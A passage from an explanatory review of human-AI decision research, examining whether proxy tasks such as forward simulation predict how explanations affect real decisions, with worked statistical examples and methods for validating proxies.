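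This account is plausible, but the experiments support it only loosely. The difference in mental demand was just 0.15 points, and mental demand is not among the measures listed for the decision task. Skipping explanations would account for the missed errors but not for the higher trust in ingredients. Explaining that trust requires assuming that people mistake effort for competence, which the experiments didn't test.

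The proxy task also may not have forced participants to pay much attention to the explanations. The true fat content was on the screen, so a participant could have scored 75% by giving the true answer every time, without reading the explanation. Participants actually averaged 64%. Based on the published figures, they gave the true answer for about 72% of meals when the AI was right and about 60% when it was wrong, so the explanations changed only about 12% of answers. When the AI had picked the wrong examples or ingredients, participants still called them appropriate about half the time.

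### Whether people skip explanations when they have the answer

Later experiments provide better evidence for the other half of the account, that people pay less attention to an explanation when it comes with the answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by measuring what people learned. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact, for example that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second gave them help with some of the facts, and the third tested what they had learned.

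The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement. For people who improved, the formula is:

learning = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) ÷ (1 − initial accuracy)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has made half the possible improvement and scores 0.5. Each row of the table comes from a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people. Participants also answered some questions where the only help was being told afterwards whether they were right.

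| Help from the simulated AI | Learning with the AI's help | Learning without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation together | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without an answer | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People learned more only when they had to work out the answer from the explanation, and this result held in a second sample. It fits the idea that a ready-made answer reduces attention to the explanation, although Gajos and Mamykina inferred attention from learning rather than measuring it. Their AI was always right, so the experiments don't show whether closer reading would have helped people catch errors.

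*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% didn't follow the instruction. A few may have read it and refused, but participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

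Their accuracy was no lower when they decided quickly, so they were not simply careless. They spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer, and it had agreed with everyone on the question that contained the hidden instruction. So people may skip explanations mainly when they see no reason to doubt the advice. If so, a proxy task would differ most from real use on easy cases, where a loan officer and the model agree.

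Spending more time on an explanation didn't guarantee better judgment either. People took about four times as long with a written explanation as with none, and when the AI disagreed with them, their odds of switching to its answer were about 6.5 times as high. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read written explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. They may have been impressed by the explanation without checking it, as Buçinca and colleagues suspected of the people who trusted ingredients.

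### Making people think during a decision

If low effort is the problem, making people think harder should change their decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to request them, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first. When the suggestion was wrong, people in these three conditions chose the right ingredient to replace 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw it immediately. They copied the AI's mistake 48% of the time, compared with 64%.

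Effort clearly matters for decisions, but this experiment doesn't show that it reverses preferences between explanations, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. People also rated the task about equally difficult in the slower conditions (2.84 out of 5) and the faster ones (2.86). Either they didn't think much harder in the slower conditions, or a single question about difficulty can't detect the extra effort. The account of the 2020 reversal relies on similar ratings.

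The slower conditions may also have worked without making anyone read the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina found no extra learning when people answered first and then saw the AI's answer and explanation. They suggest that answering first may make people reflect on their own knowledge and stick to their own judgment.

In both lines of research, people who said they enjoy thinking hard benefited more from such designs on some measures. When Gajos and Mamykina gave explanations without answers, these people scored 0.39 for learning, compared with 0.26 for everyone else. They may read explanations even when they don't have to, so a proxy task could predict decisions better for some participants than for others.

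### Whether thinking aloud had the same effect

Buçinca and colleagues also brought 11 people, mostly graduate students, into a lab to do the decision task while thinking aloud. All saw both advice and explanations. The researchers expected them to resemble the online decision group, but their opinions were closer to those of the proxy group. Eight preferred examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk made people think about the explanations, just as the proxy task had.

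If the students preferred examples at the same 37% rate as the online decision group, eight or more out of 11 would prefer them only about 2% of the time. But the groups differed in more than talking. The lab group were mostly graduate students aged 23 to 29, who may like examples more than online workers do, and there was no silent group of similar students for comparison.

The lab group's behaviour also didn't match the online results. Many said examples made errors easier to spot, but the group agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples. Some didn't notice that the main picture showed a different food from the four examples, and others thought the pictures were similar enough.

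Research on thinking aloud only partly supports the suspicion. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Saying their thoughts aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on their performance (r = −0.03), whereas being asked to describe or explain their thoughts improved it.

*Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, such as which place you are in after passing the runner in second place (the answer is second). If thinking aloud forced people to think analytically, it should have improved their scores. It made no detectable difference among 99 people, although a study of that size could miss a small effect.

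The lab study could still be an exception, because it isn't clear whether participants were only saying what they were thinking or also explaining it. They had to verbalise their thought process as they made each decision, and some gave reasons. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, note that software tests often blur this distinction. The task matters too. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe a study in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on a reasoning test by an average of 11 IQ points, but had no such effect on younger adults or on other tasks.

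All these findings are about performance, but the puzzle in the nutrition study is about which explanation people prefer. Talking might change that preference without changing how well they perform. A researcher could easily test this by randomly assigning people to do the decision task silently or aloud.

### Other differences between the two tasks

The proxy and decision tasks were separate experiments, and attention wasn't the only thing that could differ between them.

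| | Proxy task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
| True fat content | Shown | Hidden |
| AI's answer | Hidden | Shown |
| Wording of the explanation | Left out the AI's answer | Included the AI's answer |
| When people rated their trust | After each set of 12 meals | After every four meals |
| Pay | $2 for about 7 minutes | $5 for about 10 minutes |

Some of these differences were unavoidable, because an explanation containing the AI's answer would make the proxy task pointless, and showing the true fat content would make the decision task pointless. The pay and the timing of the trust question could easily have been the same for both tasks, though neither difference seems likely to reverse a preference.

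Knowing the true fat content is a more serious problem, because it changes what an explanation is useful for. Someone who has to judge a meal's fat content can use a list of ingredients directly. If it includes nuts and cream cheese, and they know that both are fatty, they have a good reason to say yes. Someone who already knows the fat content doesn't need the list for that, and may find it more useful to see which meals the AI confuses with each other. On this account, people preferred different explanations in the two tasks because they used them for different purposes, and they may have paid equal attention in both.

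The ratings fit this account about as well as they fit the attention account. People in the decision task rated the AI's helpfulness at 3.92 out of 5 with ingredients and 3.65 with examples, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and 68% said that the AI with ingredients was more helpful. The survey by Liao and colleagues is consistent with these ratings.

Two extra conditions would help separate the accounts. One is a version of the proxy task without the true fat content. If people then preferred ingredients, the reversal would be due more to what they knew than to how hard they had to think. The other is a version of the decision task with explanations but no answer from the AI, as in Gajos and Mamykina's third experiment. People would have to read the explanation but would still be judging the food. They should prefer examples, like the proxy group, if forced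 attention caused the reversal, and ingredients if usefulness caused it. Researchers would need to assign people at random to all four versions, with the same pay and the same questions.

### How far the result extends

Whichever account is right, people's ratings in this proxy task were a poor predictor of their ratings in a similar decision. This refutes the assumption that results from a proxy task always transfer. Buçinca and colleagues are just as cautious, hypothesizing that proxy results "may not predict" results in realistic settings.

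The experiments can't show how often transfer fails. They compared only two explanations, so the order of preference would reverse about half the time even if the two tasks were unrelated. The replication makes chance a less likely cause of this reversal, but it used almost the same setup, so it provides little evidence about other explanations, subjects or kinds of AI. Estimating how often transfer fails would require other tests, ideally with more than two explanations.

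The decision task was also a stand-in for real use. Participants didn't have to eat the meals, and few people choose lunch based on whether fat makes up a certain percentage of its nutrients. The task was closer than the proxy task to how people would use such a tool, because participants made their own judgments while they could see the AI's advice. But a person with diabetes or heart disease who relied on the tool every day would have more reason to read the explanations and more chances to learn when the AI gets things wrong.

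## Other evidence on transfer, and how to validate a proxy task

In the nutrition experiments, some people did the proxy task and others made the decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had the same people do both.

### Predicting apartment prices

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. In the first experiment, 998 people had help from a model displayed in one of four ways, and another 252 had no model. The model used either two or eight features, and it was either "clear", with its weights on the screen, or a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The versions made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's answers came from the display.

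For each of 12 test apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers measured three gaps:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of it|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's price estimate|

prediction error = |actual price − participant's price estimate|

The clear two-feature model was simple enough for mental arithmetic:

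predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this formula were much better than the other participants at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001). But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). The model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have helped them. A second experiment, in which 750 people estimated prices closer to the US median, gave the same results.

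The clear models also made people worse at noticing a mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula values it at an implausible $1,516,000. A participant who worked out that figure would score perfectly on the proxy task. But when people estimated the price themselves, those with a clear model stayed closer to the model's figure than those with a black box, in both the first experiment (p = 0.003) and the second (p < 0.001). For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's.

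A researcher with only the simulation results would have chosen the clear two-feature model, which had no advantage on ordinary apartments and a disadvantage on the strangest one. But the simulation task did identify the worst display. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and also gave the least accurate price estimates. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared in both experiments. Forward simulation may be better at ruling out unusable displays than at picking the best one.

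When the same people do both tasks, the first can affect the second. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. For the three-bathroom apartment, people shown a black-box model had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Those low guesses may have pulled down their price estimates. If so, the proxy task itself caused part of the difference.

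Two more experiments tested this. In the third, 999 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the clear models did no detectable harm. In the fourth, 800 people skipped the simulation task and the harm returned, so the simulation guesses can't have been the only cause. The harm mostly disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers in a clear model distract people from the apartment itself.

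### When understanding and results improved together

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. For five days, 62 people used an internet radio station that recommended music, and adjusted it with feedback such as "too mellow". Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on using the station, and 30 randomly chosen participants had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar. Participants then took a six-question test on which adjustment would best produce a given result. People whose test scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort (p = 0.041).

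The researchers assigned the extra tutorial at random, and it improved understanding, with higher test scores on both the first day (p = 0.004) and the last (p < 0.001). But it had no detectable effect on people's satisfaction with the playlists (p = 0.13), and final test scores didn't predict satisfaction either (p = 0.27). The randomised part of the study therefore resembles the apartment experiments, in which better understanding didn't lead to better results, although 62 people are too few to rule out a benefit.

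The hopeful finding is only a correlation, and improvement on the test accounted for 7% of the variation in people's ratings. People who were already getting good playlists may have kept experimenting and learned more as a result. Kulesza and colleagues doubt that people learned from adjusting the station, because the number of adjustments correlated with improvement only in the group with the extra tutorial (r = 0.39, compared with 0.01 in the group without it). But with groups this small, the two correlations do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.13).

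In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had more control over what people needed to learn. Online workers checked objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also press a "Compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin failed on certain objects, such as small circles, and workers had to discover which. They earned less when the rule behind Marvin's failures was more complicated or when the objects had more features.

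Because the researchers set the rule, this is good evidence that simpler patterns of error cause better results. It doesn't test transfer, because the researchers inferred the workers' mental models from the same choices that earned the money, rather than measuring them separately. They also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spam, which may have removed people who tried to learn the rule and failed.

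Payoffs affected the results too. When some of Marvin's mistakes fell outside the rule, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near 50%. In that condition, Marvin was correct on 85% of the objects outside the rule, so accepting its advice on them earned only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Workers had little reason to stop pressing "Compute", even if they had learned the rule.

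Bansal and colleagues describe related experiments that give better evidence of cause. In these experiments, replacing an AI with a more accurate version could make people's results worse if the new version made errors where the old one had not. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) explains that people learn over many interactions when to trust an AI. An update can make that knowledge wrong without changing people's skill or motivation.

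*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) also reports that people with better mental models got better results. Its participants fought simulated battles alongside AIs that the researchers had sabotaged. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out could lure the enemy elsewhere. But the link between mental models and results may exist only because good players are better at both understanding the AI and winning.

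In the assembly line and battle tasks, people benefited from knowing when the AI would fail. In the apartment experiments, participants learned what the model would predict, which they were about to see anyway. Researchers who care about decisions may therefore do better with a proxy task that asks people to predict when the AI will fail than with forward simulation.

### Matching papers to reviewers

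A proxy task can also be a simpler version of the real decision. A group at Carnegie Mellon University took this approach after working on the second fraud experiment, which took analysts away from their normal work. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), two members describe how the group's next project began with a proxy study. The real task was to match papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. Organisers choose from a list that an algorithm has ranked by similarity.

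Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, used news articles instead of papers and reviewers. Their 271 online participants read a summary and had three minutes to pick which of three articles it came from. Each article had a similarity score from an algorithm. A control group saw only the scores, and four other groups also saw highlighted text. On the 12 hard questions, where the articles covered similar events, the control group was right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.2% with SHAP, which highlighted the words behind the score, and to 36.7% with an automatic summary of each article. It rose to 58.6% with the researchers' own method, which highlighted sentences similar in meaning to those in the summary. Another version of their method, based on shared words, also helped. Most people in all four groups said the highlights were helpful,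 including the two groups that the highlights had made less accurate.

This task keeps an important part of the real job, because people see the algorithm's advice and make their own choice. But its design probably favoured the winning method. If more than one article fitted a summary, the researchers added a detail that only the correct article contained, and highlighting similar sentences is a good way to find such a detail. In the real job, a conference organiser has to judge expertise, and several reviewers may be suitable. It was also hard for SHAP to help, since the algorithm was right on only a third of the hard questions, no better than picking an article at random.

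The study shows that a popular explanation can make a decision worse, but it is weaker evidence about what would help organisers. Chen and Talwalkar planned to test the method in more realistic settings, and warn that even a proxy task designed with an expert may not generalise.

### Recent studies

Direct tests of transfer, which must use the same explanations in both a proxy task and a decision, still seem to be rare in research from 2025 and 2026. Recent studies more often concentrate on one or the other. For example, Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested people on forward and counterfactual simulation. Sun uses a simulated user's accuracy to estimate how useful explanations would be to people, justifying this with an "established positive correlation" between simulatability and how useful people judge an explanation to be. Even if that correlation is strong, people can rate an explanation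 as useful when it makes their decisions worse, as most users of SHAP did in the matching study.

Baer and colleagues accept that forward simulation may not predict how well people and AI work together, but they call it a minimal requirement. In their view, an explanation that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve their decisions. That seems reasonable for explanations of how a model works, but other information can also improve decisions. The warning in the apartment experiments told people nothing about the model's formula and still helped them correct its mistakes.

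Recent studies of decision-making have found that explanations have small effects or none. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw an AI's answer, but adding explanations produced no detectable further improvement (p = 0.96). The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 106 experimental studies and found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. If the effects are usually this small,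 a proxy task has to predict small differences, which makes it hard to validate.

### Comparing rankings on both tasks

To validate a proxy task, a researcher can test several types of explanation on both the proxy and the decision it stands in for, then check whether the rankings agree. Both tasks should use the same AI and the same cases. Each participant should be randomly assigned to only one task, so that doing the proxy can't influence the decision.

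Suppose a bank tests six types of explanation. Each gain is the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, over a control group without explanations. The numbers are invented.

| Explanation | Proxy gain | Decision gain | Proxy rank | Decision rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 8 | −2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
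| E | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 28. For n explanations, Spearman's rank correlation is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squared differences ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

The rank correlation here is 1 − 168 ÷ 210 = 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Type A ranks first on the proxy but improves decisions by one point, while B, the best choice, improves them by four. Choosing by the proxy therefore gives the bank three points less improvement than choosing B. Picking a type at random would have improved decisions by 1.3 points on average, slightly more than A does. But a researcher who used the proxy only to choose two finalists, and then tested both on the decision, would have found B.

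A proxy task can correlate highly with the real decision and still rank the wrong type of explanation first. It is therefore useful to report, along with the correlation, how much worse people decide with the proxy's top-ranked type than with the best one. If people decide almost equally well with the top two types, confusing them hardly matters.

Comparing two types of explanation isn't enough to show whether a proxy works, because their order on the two tasks can only match or reverse. In the example, nine of the 15 possible pairs have the same order on both tasks and six have the opposite order. A researcher would conclude that the proxy works after testing only A and C, but that it fails after testing only A and B. The nutrition experiments have this limitation because they compared only two types of explanation.

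Even six types is a small sample. If the two tasks were unrelated, a correlation of 0.2 or more would occur by chance about 36% of the time. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the correlation has to reach about 0.89 with six types, or about 0.65 with ten.

The gains also have to be measured precisely. If people are right about 70% of the time, a study needs roughly 3,700 independent decisions per type of explanation to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a gain of one point from a gain of four. At 30 decisions per person, each type needs more than 120 people, and more still if some people are consistently better than others. In smaller studies, random error will change the rankings, which usually makes a good proxy look worse than it is.

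The bank has to choose between explanations, so it needs to know whether the ones that improve performance on the proxy also improve decisions. It is easier to test whether the individuals who do well on the proxy also make good decisions, but a link there wouldn't show which explanation to choose, because people who are careful or good with numbers may do well on both tasks whichever explanation they see.

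### A table of methods and real tasks

A successful validation would cover one proxy and one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a much larger effort, a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and cells recording how well each method worked on each task. One cell might show how much a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

An algorithm could then look for patterns in the table, much as a streaming service predicts what someone will like from the ratings of similar viewers. With matrix factorisation, the algorithm describes each task and each method with a few numbers and estimates an empty cell by combining them. With two numbers for each, the estimate is:

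predicted performance = (task's first number × method's first number) + (task's second number × method's second number)

The first number might reflect time pressure, with a high value for tasks people do in a hurry and for methods whose explanations they can read quickly. The algorithm wouldn't label the number, so researchers would have to guess what it represents. They could then check the guess with cheaper experiments on simplified tasks, for example by changing only the time limit. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest properties of methods that might matter, such as how many pieces of information an explanation contains and whether it groups them into larger units.

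Proxy tasks could have rows in the same table. If forward simulation with loan applications had nearly the same pattern of results as real lending, it would be a good proxy for lending, and the table might show which other jobs it could stand in for.

The main obstacle is cost, because each cell in the table pairs a real task with a method and needs its own experiment. Ten tasks and six methods would require 60 experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted shared collections of real problems, linked to experts who had agreed to work on them for pay. One collection might contain lending cases for a lawyer to check for discrimination. Small effects are also a problem, because an algorithm can't find reliable patterns in a table that is mostly noise.

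### How much an explanation could help at best

An explanation may also fail to improve a decision because there is little to improve. Guo and colleagues propose checking this before running a study. The researcher lists the possible actions, the possible facts and a score for each combination, and collects past cases where the facts are known. The researcher then calculates how well a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with and without information about each case.

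In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5 either way. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease, and their scans divide them into two equal groups, one with a 70% risk and the other with a 10% risk. (These percentages are invented, as are the doctors' decisions below.)

| Who decides | What they do | Average score |
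|---|---|---|
| Rational agent without the scans | Skips every biopsy | 0.50 |
| Doctors with the scans | Biopsy 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group | 0.54 |
| Doctors with the scans and an explanation | Make somewhat better choices | 0.56 |
| Rational agent with the scans | Biopsies only the high-risk group | 0.60 |

Information about individual patients can raise the score by at most 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which Guo and colleagues call the theoretic value of explanation. The doctors achieve 0.04 of this on their own, so an explanation could add at most 0.06, its human-complementary value. Its behavioural value is the gain it produces in a randomised experiment, here 0.02, or a third of what was possible. If the doctors had scored 0.59 on their own, even a perfect explanation could have added only 0.01.

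The same reasoning helps explain why an explanation can raise proxy scores by 12 points but improve decisions by only one point. Forward simulation leaves a lot of room for improvement, because a model's output usually follows entirely from its inputs and an ideal participant could predict it every time. Lending decisions leave less room, because repayment also depends on events that aren't in any application, such as a later illness.

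The upper limit can't show which explanation to choose, because it is the same for all typical explanations. These add no information to the case and the model's prediction, so they can only help people who can't extract all of that information by themselves. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate how well a rational agent would do with each explanation alone, but they caution that this ranking may not match what helps people.

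Their reanalysis of an earlier study gives a reason for that caution. People in the study judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with LIME heatmaps, 8 with similar examples, and 7 with heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Random highlights contain no useful information about whether a review is fake, so something other than the explanations' content must have helped.

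In a second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The calculation showed that the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgments had missed, and the measured effects were between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure. This agreement is encouraging, but they already knew the result, so the method still needs to correctly predict results before they are known.

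The calculation also depends on good data. With complex inputs such as scans, chance patterns can look like useful information and make the limit too high, so Guo and colleagues group similar cases and check the result on new ones. People may also know things that the data leaves out, such as how a patient looks. Guo and colleagues therefore treat people's decisions as an extra source of information. This requires real decisions, and in their biopsy example they reconstructed the doctors' choices from written reports with a set of rules.

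A more basic problem is that somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. Researchers who are unsure can repeat the calculation with different scores, but, as Doshi-Velez and Kim argued, some goals are hard to write down. Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* presents the approach for a general audience, and one reader's comment raises this problem. The reader imagines a loan officer who learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan out of fairness, but if the score counts only repayments, the explanation could appear to have made the decision worse. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the score omits something important.
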